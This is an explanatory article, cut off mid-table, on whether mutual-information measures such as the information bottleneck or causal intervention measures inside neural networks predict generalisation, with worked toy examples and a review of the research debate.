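# Does causal structure inside neural networks predict generalisation? Causal measures and mutual information compared

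## What does it mean to predict generalisation from inside a network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples. Generalisation is how well the network then performs on inputs that were not among those examples. People usually measure it by holding some examples back from training, running the network on them and counting the mistakes. This works only for the kinds of input somebody thought to hold back. The alternative is to look for something in the network's internal workings that predicts how well it will generalise.

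Researchers mainly study a network's internal workings by recording how its parts respond to data, or by changing one part and watching what happens to the others. They disagree about which approach bears on generalisation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. They say it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests and correlational methods handle badly.

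### Layers, units and weights

The simplest design is the feedforward network, in which units sit in layers and numbers pass in one direction, from input to output. Each unit takes the outputs of the units in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up (usually with a constant, the bias) and puts the total through an activation function. For unit j:

a_j = f(w_1j·a_1 + w_2j·a_2 + … + b_j)

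Here a_1, a_2 and so on are the activations of the previous layer, the w's are weights, b_j is the bias and f is the activation function. Two common choices for f are the sigmoid, which squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1, and the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear f, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

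Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, studied networks small enough to picture. One of them classifies iris flowers. It takes in four numbers, passes them through two layers of five units each, and outputs three numbers, one per class. It has no biases, so its 60 weights (4×5 + 5×5 + 5×3) determine its output for any input. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. Large language models have billions of weights and more complex parts, but they also compute layer by layer. A "unit" in such a model can be one coordinate of a layer's activations.

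### What counts as generalising

The training set is the examples used to fit the network's weights, and the test set is separate examples that play no part in training. Anyone can compute the error on the training set, but people care about the average error over all the data the source could produce. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate this average exactly, so the test set is used to estimate it. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training set and on new data from the same distribution. A network with 100% accuracy on the training set and 80% on the test set has a gap of about 20 points.

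A network can have a small generalisation gap and still perform poorly. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained network. If it guesses among ten equally common classes, it gets roughly 10% right on both the training and test sets, so it has almost no gap.

A perfect training score doesn't show that a network will generalise. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, start from the finding that deep networks can fit randomly labelled data perfectly and then do very badly on held-out data. Two networks can therefore have identical training scores but very different gaps between training and held-out performance, which is a good reason to look for another quantity that distinguishes them.

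All of this assumes that the new inputs come from the same probability distribution as the training data. Performance on such inputs is called in-distribution performance. Out-of-distribution performance is performance on inputs from a different distribution. *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that is trained on data from a park in daytime and then has to drive in a city at night. No single score measures out-of-distribution performance, because a network may handle one change, such as night, and fail at another, such as snow.

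In-distribution accuracy can also hide large differences between networks. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other requires them to nest properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data. But the networks differed in how they classified strings like ")(", which pass the counting rule and fail the nesting rule.

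### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it. For a variable X whose outcomes x have probabilities p(x):

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

Information is measured in bits. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) explains that each bit of information rules out half of the remaining probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict.

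Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂[ p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ]

H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin (X) and a clerk writes down the result (Y), getting it wrong one time in ten. Before reading the note, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss. After reading "heads", the reader gives heads a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The note therefore provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the toss. It would provide none if the clerk were wrong half the time, but a full bit if the clerk were always wrong, because the reader could reverse the recorded result.

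Mutual information is the same whichever variable comes first, so it doesn't show which one caused the other. It also depends on both the coin and the clerk. If the coin lands heads 99 times in 100, the notes of a clerk who records one toss in ten wrongly contain only about 0.025 bits of information about the tosses, even though the clerk's error rate hasn't changed.

In a network, X might be the input and Y the activations of some layer while a data set runs through. A score of this sort is an input-response measure, which researchers compute from recordings without altering anything inside the network.

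### Seeing a unit active and making it active

An intervention sets a unit or a whole layer to a chosen value, regardless of its inputs. It is written do(x), a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causation. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the operation as surgery on a model, in which a constant replaces the rule that computes X and every other rule stays the same. Everything downstream of X is then computed from the new value, and nothing upstream changes.

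*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains about the smallest case in which seeing and setting give different answers. Let U be a fair coin, and let X and Y both copy it. Anyone who sees that X = 1 can be certain that Y = 1. Anyone who sets X to 1 has left U as it was, and Y is still 1 only half the time:

Pr(Y=1 | X=1) = 1, but Pr(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = ½

Two units in a network can have the same mutual information with the output even though only one of them affects it. Suppose U is a first-layer unit that is active for pictures containing fur, and X and Y are second-layer units that both copy U. The output for "cat" has a large weight from Y and a weight of zero from X. X and Y are identical in every recording, so they have the same mutual information with the output, and recording more activations would not distinguish them. Forcing Y on changes the output, but forcing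 X on does not.

Artificial networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, note that one can treat a trained network itself as a causal model, with its units as the variables and its weights as the mechanisms. To intervene, a researcher only has to change a number partway through a computation. A thorough set of interventions on a large model still takes many runs.

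Observing a network's activations and intervening on them support different conclusions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that refuses some requests. If the activations h at some layer help to predict refusal, then p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). The layer may still have no part in producing the refusal, because an earlier layer could be influencing both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes the rate of refusal, so that p(refusal | do(h)) differs from p(refusal), then the layer does affect refusal under the conditions of the test. Even so, it may not be *the* mechanism of refusal, and the effect may not generalise to new kinds of prompt.

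A network's causal structure is the full set of dependencies that interventions would reveal. This is different from whether the network learns causal relations in the outside world, such as that smoking causes cancer.

### Two views of what explains generalisation

On one view, a network generalises because of the information its units carry about inputs and labels. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) argue for this view in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Their test problem had 4,096 equally likely inputs, or 12 bits of information, and a yes-or-no label carrying about 1 bit. A layer could therefore discard about 11 of the 12 bits and still support the right answer, and a layer that had done so could retain little about the quirks of particular training examples. They plotted each layer's mutual information with the input against its mutual information with the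 label, on what they call the information plane, and reported that most of training is spent on this kind of compression. They wrote that they believe it to be "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting", which means learning the quirks of the training examples along with the general pattern. The view is attractive because generalisation is a relation between a network and some data, and mutual information takes both into account.

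On the other view, the explanation lies in how units influence one another. This form of the view comes from a 2020 paper by Marrow and colleagues, which states that "definitionally, generalizability must be a function of a DNN's causal structure" (a DNN is a deep neural network), though elsewhere it treats the link as a hypothesis to explore. They reason that mutual information changes with the inputs, as the clerk's notes did with the coin, whereas generalisation extends to data sets nobody has defined yet, so the explanation should lie in what stays fixed across data sets. They proposed measuring causal structure with effective information, which is the mutual information between one layer and the next when an experimenter sets the first at random.

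A feature inside a network can predict how the network will generalise without causing that behaviour. Li and colleagues used a network's attention patterns, which record how heavily it draws on each part of the input, to predict which parenthesis rule it would follow. When they disabled the parts that produced these patterns, they found that some had been working against the rule their patterns predicted. They defend the method by comparing it to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance from correlations alone. Huang and colleagues, however, found that features with a known causal role were better predictors on unfamiliar inputs, so we can't assume that either kind of feature predicts better.

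### Three prediction tasks

"Predicting generalisation" can mean at least three different jobs, and a measure may be good at one and useless at another.

One task is to predict which of several trained networks generalises better. The measure gives each network a score, and researchers check whether the scores correlate with test results. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image-classifying networks, which they trained with systematically varied settings. Some of the measures failed in surprising ways. The same task arises out of distribution. For example, the parenthesis networks all behave alike on familiar strings, and the task is to predict which of them will apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones.

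Another is to predict when, during training, a network will start to generalise. The standard setting is grokking, in which a network fits its training set early, does badly on the test set for a long stretch and then improves sharply. A progress measure is a quantity inside the network that changes during that stretch. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses copies of networks saved at successive points in training to test whether either of two types of progress measure gives advance notice of the improvement. A measure that changes at the same time as test accuracy may help to explain the improvement, but it is no more useful for forecasting than test accuracy itself.

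The last job is to predict which unfamiliar inputs a given model will get right. In one task from Huang and colleagues, a language model has to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. They then replace the dollar sign with a lira sign. The arithmetic is unchanged, but changes like this lower the model's accuracy, and the aim is to predict whether its answer to each question is still correct. The predictor may learn from familiar questions with the model's answers marked right or wrong, but it gets no marked answers from the unfamiliar ones. The model's average accuracy doesn't help, because it is the same number for every question.

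## What do mutual-information measures record, and do they track generalisation?

The information bottleneck is the best-known attempt to explain generalisation with mutual information. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced it in 1999 as a general method for compressing data, and Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied it to neural networks in 2015. In this account, a good layer keeps whatever in the input helps to predict the label and discards the rest. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs should keep information about the animal and discard information about the sofa it is sitting on.

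### The bottleneck and the information plane

Write X for the input, Y for the label and T for the activations of a whole layer, taken together as one variable. The aim is to find the T that minimises

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

The number β sets how much weight the objective gives to information about the label. If β is close to zero, the best T carries no information, and if β is very large, the best T keeps everything relevant to the label and as little else as possible. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that ordinary training achieves this objective even though it isn't part of the training loss, and they reported that the layers of their trained networks lay very close to the theoretical optimum.

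The information plane plots each layer at each moment of training as one point, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. A layer that preserves the input completely sits in the top right corner. An ideal layer has the lowest I(X;T) it can reach without lowering I(T;Y). Each layer computes its activations only from the layer before, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about the input or the label than that layer did. From input to output, the points therefore never move right or up.

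### From activations to bits

To place a layer on the plane, someone has to turn its activations into probabilities. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 4,096 inputs were the possible patterns of 12 binary digits, and the layers of their network narrowed from 12 units to 2. The hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped activation function whose output lies between −1 and 1. The estimate goes like this:

1. Run all 4,096 patterns through the network and record every activation.
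2. Cut the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, and replace each activation with the number of its bin.
3. Treat the list of bin numbers across a layer as that layer's state, and count how many patterns produce each state.
4. Compute the entropy of the states from these counts.

The network always gives the same activations for the same input, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T), the entropy of the states. To find I(T;Y), we count the states separately for each label to compute H(T|Y), then subtract it from H(T).

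If every pattern has its own state, the layer's score is log₂(4,096) = 12 bits. If the patterns merge in pairs, there are 2,048 states and the score is 11 bits. If half the patterns fall into one state and half into another, the score is 1 bit. Even a layer of three units has 30³ = 27,000 possible states, more than enough for each of the 4,096 patterns to have its own. The analyst chooses the bins, and the network computes with the unrounded activations.

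### Fitting and compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies of the network, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the patterns. They saw two phases, which they called fitting and compression. During fitting, the layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training set). During compression, the layers lost information about the input over thousands of further epochs.

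They attributed the compression to noise in training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, computes each weight update from a small random batch of examples. At around epoch 350, the variation in updates between batches became larger than the average update. They argued that the weights then wandered randomly among settings that kept the training error low, and that this removed details of the input that didn't matter for the label.

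Their results complicate the link between compression and generalisation. When they trained on 5% of the patterns instead of 85%, both phases still appeared, but the layers lost information about the label during compression. They called this overfitting and attributed it largely to the compression phase. I(X;T) therefore fell both in the networks that generalised well and in those that didn't. They also calculated I(T;Y) over all 4,096 patterns, including those left out of training, so I(T;Y) is already a kind of test score and only I(X;T) could count as a predictor of generalisation.

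### Why the exact value says nothing

A worse problem with the horizontal axis is that I(X;T) is infinite when the input is a continuous quantity, such as a length, and the network is deterministic with a smooth activation function. Such a network passes on every decimal place of the input in some form, and a real number has infinitely many.

Suppose instead that the input is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns. Tanh is strictly increasing, so different totals always give different activations, and for almost any choice of weights all 4,096 patterns remain distinct in every layer. I(X;T) is then exactly 12 bits, whether the network is untrained, has memorised its training set or generalises perfectly. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues describe both cases in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and credit earlier work with noticing them, including Amjad and Geiger's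 *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018). ReLU units can merge some inputs, because they turn every negative total into zero.

So the binning produced the falling curves for the tanh networks. When Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the curves with smaller and smaller bins, they flattened out at 12 bits. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) used bins as fine as the computer's arithmetic, roughly 2³² per unit. Most layers then stayed at 12 bits throughout training, and only the smallest layers near the output dipped, very late on.

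In bigger networks, even coarse bins don't help much. Goldfeld and colleagues trained an image classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and estimated mutual information using 10,000 images. With just two bins per unit, the estimate for every layer stayed close to its maximum throughout training, because a layer with many units has so many possible states that hardly any two images share one.

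### Tanh against ReLU

In work first published in 2018, Saxe and colleagues reproduced the original result using the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, and divided the range of activations into 100 bins. In the ReLU layers, information about the input only increased. Both networks did well on test data. The same contrast between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST.

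They explained it using a model with one hidden unit, whose activation is f(w·X) for a normally distributed input X. When w is small, tanh is nearly a straight line, and increasing w spreads the activations over more bins, so the score rises. When w is large, almost every input pushes the unit close to −1 or 1 (saturation), so the activations pile up in the two end bins and the score drops to about 1 bit. Weights normally start small and grow during training, so we would expect the score to rise and then fall whether or not the network is learning anything useful. With ReLU, half the inputs produce an activation of zero, and the activations for the rest keep spreading out as w grows.

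Changing the bins had an equally large effect. When Saxe and colleagues narrowed the bins near −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the same tanh network, trained in the same way.

They then looked for cases where compression and generalisation did not occur together, and found every combination of the two. Some tanh networks compressed and generalised well, but tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and overfitted. The linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation function, did not compress, yet one generalised well and another overfitted badly. To remove the randomness of small batches, they also trained networks on the whole training set at every step. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, which is evidence against random wandering as the cause of compression.

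The intuition behind the bottleneck is still sound, though, because a network can discard irrelevant information without reducing its total information about the input, I(X;T). In one experiment, 30 of the inputs mattered for the answer and 70 were pure noise. The hidden layer's information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and then fell, while I(X;T) showed no compression.

Another of their examples shows a more serious problem for comparing networks. In a network with one hidden unit and output w₂·w₁·X, dividing w₁ by some number c and multiplying w₂ by c leaves the output the same for every input, so the network generalises exactly as well as before. But to get a finite I(X;T), the analyst has to assume that noise of a fixed size is added to the hidden activation, and the same noise obscures a smaller activation more. The choice of c can therefore give I(X;T) almost any value without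 changing the network's outputs.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected the criticism in an exchange on OpenReview, a public peer-review site, which Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck*. They wrote that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and produced a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe's group tried two more estimators and still found no compression with ReLU. In 2019, Noshad and colleagues tested another estimator on the ReLU counterexample and found compression.

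Drawing on a later review by Bernhard Geiger, Lorenzen and colleagues list six studies that found a compression phase, six that didn't and nine with mixed results. One of the six that didn't was by Schwartz-Ziv himself, with Alexander Alemi, on idealised networks of infinite width. Better estimators were never likely to settle the disagreement because, as Saxe and colleagues point out, somebody has to choose the noise or the bins before there is a finite quantity to estimate.

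A more recent defence, *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), redefines the bottleneck and reports compression phases for five activation functions in a repeat of Saxe's experiments. This addresses the objection that compression depends on tanh. But to predict generalisation, compression would still have to differ in size, timing or some other way between networks that generalise and networks that don't.

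### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues worked out what the binned score records, if not mutual information. They built networks with a little random noise in every hidden unit, during both training and use. This makes the noise part of the computation, so I(X;T) is finite and depends on the weights. Small amounts of noise did not increase errors on MNIST, where networks with and without noise both made about 50 errors on average.

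In these networks, I(X;T) fell when the activations for inputs of the same class moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. The smallest example has one tanh unit and four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. As the weight grows, the activations for the first three inputs converge at the lower end of the tanh curve, and the mutual information dips each time another one joins. Another small network, which uses a variant of ReLU, clusters its inputs without saturating, so compression can occur without saturation.

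In ordinary networks, the binned score rose and fell with the same clustering. It is best described as a measure of how tightly a layer's activations bunch together at a resolution the analyst picked.

Clustering could still matter for generalisation. Goldfeld and colleagues compared the noisy tanh network with a version whose weights were constrained so that few units saturated. The constraint almost eliminated compression, and test accuracy was 98%, against 97% without it. In the unconstrained network, the loss on test data began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two of the layers were compressing. The difference in accuracy is small, the problem is a toy one, and the constraint may have helped for reasons unrelated to compression. But the result counts against the view that compression produces generalisation, and Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the two "may not be causally related".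 The question is still open eight years later. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) compares the two kinds of compression in state-of-the-art networks and offers the link to generalisation only as a conjecture.

### Exact values in quantised networks

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the need for analyst-chosen bins by training networks whose activations could take only 256 values per unit. This rounding, known as quantisation, happens inside the network, so later layers receive the rounded numbers, and one can compute I(X;T) exactly by counting.

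On the original 4,096 patterns, averaged over 50 runs, the output layer went through both fitting and compression, whichever activation function the hidden layers used. Among the hidden layers, only the last one in the tanh network compressed, and none of the ReLU layers did. So the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported wasn't purely an artefact of binning, but Saxe and colleagues were right that it isn't general.

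The same team also repeated the older experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins and got different results each time. With 30 bins, the estimates for the ReLU network violated the data processing inequality, because some layers appeared to hold more information about the label than the layers that fed them.

On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues found a little compression in a ReLU network that passed every image through a layer of two units, but that network reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks without such a narrow layer got above 95%, and nearly all their layers stayed at the maximum score throughout. The measure was therefore informative only for the less accurate network. Lorenzen and colleagues call the exact analysis "a limited tool for analysing deep learning".

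### Bounds on the generalisation gap

The plots could never have shown more than a correlation. A theorem could do better, by guaranteeing that a network with low I(X;T) has a small generalisation gap. Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured one in 2019:

gap ≤ √( (2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2n )

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Take n = 3,482, which is 85% of the 4,096 patterns, and δ = 0.05. If the formula were right, it would guarantee only that the gap in error rate is below 77 percentage points for a layer with 12 bits, but compressing the layer to 6 bits would lower that limit to 10 points.

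A layer that carries little information about its input may still generalise badly if the layer was learned from the training data, as it nearly always is. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues gave a counterexample in 2020. The problem also appears in a simple case, where a layer has one unit that outputs the memorised label (0 or 1) for each training input and 0 for everything else. The layer carries at most 1 bit about the input, so it is highly compressed, and it fits the training data perfectly, but its output is useless for predicting the labels of new inputs.

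Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a version that survives this case. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, it is:

gap ≲ √( (I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n )

I(X;T|Y) is the information a layer holds about the input beyond what the label accounts for. S is the training set, and φ is the learned function that maps inputs to that layer's activations. I(φ;S) is small if a different sample of training data would have produced much the same function. It is large for the memorising unit, so the guarantee correctly no longer applies.

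This is the best result in support of the information bottleneck. Kawaguchi and colleagues also report that, in experiments across a range of architectures, estimates of the main factors in their bounds strongly predicted the generalisation gap. But the bound works in only one direction, so a network with a high score may still generalise well, and they state that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control the gap but not a necessary one. The theorem also requires I(φ;S), and activations recorded from a single trained network are not enough to calculate it.

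### Information in the weights

I(φ;S) belongs to a separate family of measures, which people often confuse with the bottleneck because both are called compression. I(X;T) measures how much a layer's activations reveal about the current input, while the other family measures how much the trained weights, W, reveal about the training set. Xu and Raginsky used this second kind of measure to bound the generalisation gap in 2017, and Achille and Soatto also treat the weights as uncertain.

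The theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues contains a bound of this type as a special case. When the layer in question is the network's output, the term for information about the input drops out. With the weights in place of φ, what remains is:

gap ≤ R·√( (I(W;S)·ln 2 + G) / 2n )

R is the largest loss the network incurs on any example, and G is a remainder that matters less as n grows. Suppose the labels are coin flips and the network memorises all n of them. The weights then hold at least n bits about the training set, so the bound is at least √(ln 2 / 2), or 59 percentage points, even without G. The true gap is about 50 points, since the network classifies all the training examples correctly but only about half of new ones. If the weights held only one bit per hundred examples, the same calculation would give 6 points.

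This quantity also avoids the rescaling problem. Dividing one weight by a fixed c and multiplying the next by c changes the weights' values but not their mutual information with the training set.

I(W;S) depends on what the training procedure would have done with other training sets, so two networks from the same procedure have the same value, and it can't be used to tell which one generalises better. It can be infinite when training is deterministic. Nobody has a practical way to estimate it for networks with millions of weights.

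In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a computable substitute. They start from the description length of a network's weights, the number of bits needed to write them down, which is an upper limit on the information the weights can hold about the training set. To bound that number, they imagine a sender who has the training labels and a receiver who has everything else (the inputs, the starting weights and the training recipe). The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train a network on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block, so labels that the network predicts confidently and correctly take few bits. The regret is the total number of bits sent minus the number the labels would have taken under the final network. They prove that the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length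 of the weights when the final network fits its training data almost perfectly.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small colour photographs, the regret tracked the generalisation gap with correlations above 0.9. This result is strong but not very surprising, because each block of labels is predicted by a network that hasn't yet trained on it, which makes the regret much like an ordinary held-out test. The regret could be useful when there is no data to spare for testing, but it is computed entirely from the networks' predictions, without examining their hidden units.

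## How does a causal measure differ from mutual information?

The formula for mutual information works with probabilities from any source. The measures in the last section took them from recordings of a network running on data. A causal measure can use the same formula with probabilities from an experiment, in which someone sets a unit to various values and records what happens downstream. For a unit a and an output y:

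I(â;y) = Σ q(a) · p(y|do(a)) · log₂[ p(y|do(a)) / r(y) ]

The hat on a means that the experimenter sets its value. The intervention distribution q(a) is how often the experimenter picks each value, and r(y) is how often each value of y then occurs overall. Ordinary mutual information uses p(y|a) in place of p(y|do(a)), and p(a) in place of q(a). Only the first difference concerns causation, because it replaces setting a with observing it. The second changes how often each value of a comes up.

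### Three small examples

Every unit in these examples is either on (1) or off (0).

The first example is a numerical version of the earlier case of the two fur units. It shows confounding, where a common cause makes two variables match. The input x is a fair coin, units a and b both copy it, and the output y copies a and ignores b. On recorded data, I(b;y) is 1 bit, but it drops to 0 bits when an experimenter sets b at random. The score for a is 1 bit whether a is recorded or set at random. The recorded score for b is still useful for prediction, because b predicts y as well as a does as long as x continues to drive both units.

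The second example is about frequency. Let y = a AND b, so that y is on only when both units are on. (A ReLU unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes this.) Let a be a fair coin, and let b be on a fraction s of the time, independently of a. Then

I(a;y) = H(s/2) − ½·H(s)

where H(s) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability s. The score is about 0.96 bits if b is on 99% of the time, 0.31 bits if it is on half the time and 0.005 bits if it is on 1% of the time. The weights are the same in all three cases. When b is nearly always on, y is nearly a copy of a, and when b is nearly always off, a hardly ever makes a difference.

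Nothing confounds a and y here, so an experimenter who sets a by tossing a coin and leaves b alone gets the same three numbers. Intervening on one unit therefore doesn't make a score independent of the data; the experimenter has to set b as well. If separate coin tosses set a and b, the score for a is 0.31 bits whatever the data look like.

The last example is about joint influence. Let y = a XOR b, which is on when exactly one of a and b is on, and let a and b be independent fair coins. (No single sigmoid or ReLU unit can compute this, so y would be two layers further on.) Knowing only a doesn't help predict y, so I(a;y) is 0, and so is I(b;y). Together a and b determine y, so I(a,b;y) is 1 bit. Setting a at random also gives a score of 0, even though flipping a flips y on every input. Causal measures that treat units one at a time can therefore miss joint effects, just as measures based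 on recorded activity can. Marrow and colleagues concede this about one of their scores, which adds up the mutual information between pairs of units.

### Running the network is already an experiment

Marrow and colleagues contrast their method with standard mutual information, which they call a measure of correlation. That is fair for two units inside a network, but it isn't right for the network's input. Nothing in the network affects the input, and the data can affect the hidden units only through the input. So the input and a layer's activations T have no common cause, and

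P(T|do(x)) = P(T|x)

When the whole dependence between two variables comes from the first influencing the second, the second has the same distribution whether the first is observed at a value or set to it (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012, *Quantifying causal influences*). Running a picture through a network means setting its input and recording how each layer responds. I(X;T), the mutual information between the input X and a layer's activity T, is therefore already a causal quantity, weighted by how often each input appears in the data.

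In the original information-plane experiment, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby gave all 4,096 input patterns equal weight, which is the same as an experimenter setting 12 binary inputs uniformly at random. Marrow and colleagues set a layer the same way when they compute effective information. The problems with I(X;T), such as its dependence on binning and its tendency to stay at 12 bits, do not come from confusing correlation with causation. A causal measure that relies on binned activations could have the same problems.

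The other axis of the information plane, I(T;Y), is different because changing a layer's activations, T, can't change the true label, Y, such as which animal is in a photograph. If an experimenter set T at random, its mutual information with the label would be zero in every network. I(T;Y) measures how well someone could work out the label from the layer.

The argument about the input also applies only to the input as a whole. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a single pixel can have high mutual information with a unit that gives it a weight of zero.

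In a simple feedforward network, Ay and Polani's causal measure equals mutual information when applied to whole hidden layers. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, prove that the two are equal in a chain, where each variable depends only on the one before. The layers form such a chain if we treat each one as a single variable. With skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers and are standard in large language models, the layers no longer form a chain.

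Causal and recorded scores therefore differ sharply when we compute them between individual units, or between groups of units smaller than a layer. Units in the same layer usually share inputs, so we should expect confounding among them.

### Identical recordings, different mechanisms

Ay and Polani compare their measure, information flow, to putting dye in a river. If the dye doesn't occur there naturally, any dye found downstream must have come from where someone put it in. Random noise that an experimenter adds to a unit works the same way, because it is independent of everything else in the system. They point out that the comparison is limited because amounts of information, unlike amounts of water, don't add up.

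The information flow from A to B uses the formula at the start of this section, except that the experimenter can also hold a third set of units, S, at chosen values while measuring the effect of A. The values of A and S keep the frequencies they have when the system runs normally.

One of their examples has the same wiring as the confounding example, with a and b both copying a fair coin x, and compares two mechanisms for y. In the first, y copies a. In the second, y copies a when a and b agree, and is a coin toss when they disagree. Since a and b never disagree in the data, the two systems produce identical recordings, and no score based on those recordings can distinguish them. With b held fixed, the information flow from a to y is 1 bit in the first system and 0.31 bits in the second.

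This matters for generalisation because an unfamiliar input might make a and b differ for the first time. Similarly, the parenthesis networks described earlier all behaved alike on familiar strings but differently on new ones. An intervention can make a and b differ before such an input arrives. It can also produce combinations of activations that no input would cause, and we may learn nothing about generalisation from those.

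### Prediction and causal effect in a cellular automaton

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared the two kinds of measure on a cellular automaton, a system whose rules are completely known. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours, and every cell follows the same rule. Under the rule they chose, most of the row cycles through a repeating background pattern, and small disturbances called gliders travel across it.

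The predictive measure was transfer entropy, the number of bits a neighbour's state adds to the prediction of a cell's next state when the cell's own recent history is already known. The history was the cell's previous 16 states. For influence travelling one cell to the right, transfer entropy was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when the other neighbour's state was also known. The information flow was 0.523 bits.

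The difference came largely from the background, where each cell repeats the same sequence of states. A cell's own past is enough to predict it, and its neighbours add almost nothing. Transfer entropy is therefore high mainly in the gliders, which researchers have long regarded as the parts of the pattern that carry information. But changing a neighbour would still change a background cell, so information flow is about as strong in the background as in the gliders.

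Lizier and Prokopenko consider both results correct. They recommend information flow for finding which parts of a system affect which, and then transfer entropy for studying the system's computation. The same division makes sense for neural networks. A network's weights are the same for every input, just as the automaton's rule is the same for every cell, so a measure of wiring can identify connections that matter in principle but miss where the network does the interesting processing of a particular data set.

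They also found that observation can sometimes replace intervention. When they shortened the history to one step and accounted for the other neighbour, transfer entropy was 0.521 bits, almost the same as the information flow. This works only if the analyst knows the other causes and the data contain the important combinations. In their counterexample, a short circuit starts a fire only when something flammable is nearby. If the two are observed together only when another possible cause of fire is also present, the analyst can't link the short circuit to the fire from the recordings. Anyone who has a network's weights can avoid this problem by setting the units directly.

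### Cutting a connection

Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of a connection, which they picture as a wire. They cut the wire from a to y and feed the loose end with random values. These values have the same frequencies as a normally has, but they are independent of everything else. The strength of the connection is the relative entropy between the system's behaviour before and after the cut, which is a measure in bits of how far apart two probability distributions are. If y depends on a and b:

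C(a→y) = Σ p(a,b,y) · log₂[ p(y|a,b) / Σ p(a′)·p(y|a′,b) ]

The sum inside the logarithm runs over the replacement values a′.

Suppose a vaccine often fails in elderly people, who are also the most eager to have it. Cutting the connection between wanting the vaccine and getting it means giving out the same number of doses at random. In a neural network, the equivalent is to record a unit's activations over a data set, shuffle them among the inputs and send the shuffled values on to y.

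They chose this definition because it satisfies five conditions they argue a measure of causal strength should meet. One is that removing a connection with zero strength from the causal diagram should leave a diagram that still fits the data. Another is that if a affects y and nothing else links them, the strength should equal I(a;y). A third is that the strength should depend only on how y responds to its direct causes and on how often those causes take each combination of values.

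Applied to the three small examples, the measures give these scores, in bits:

| Unit scored | Recorded data | That unit set at random | Both a and b set at random | Connection cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding: b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
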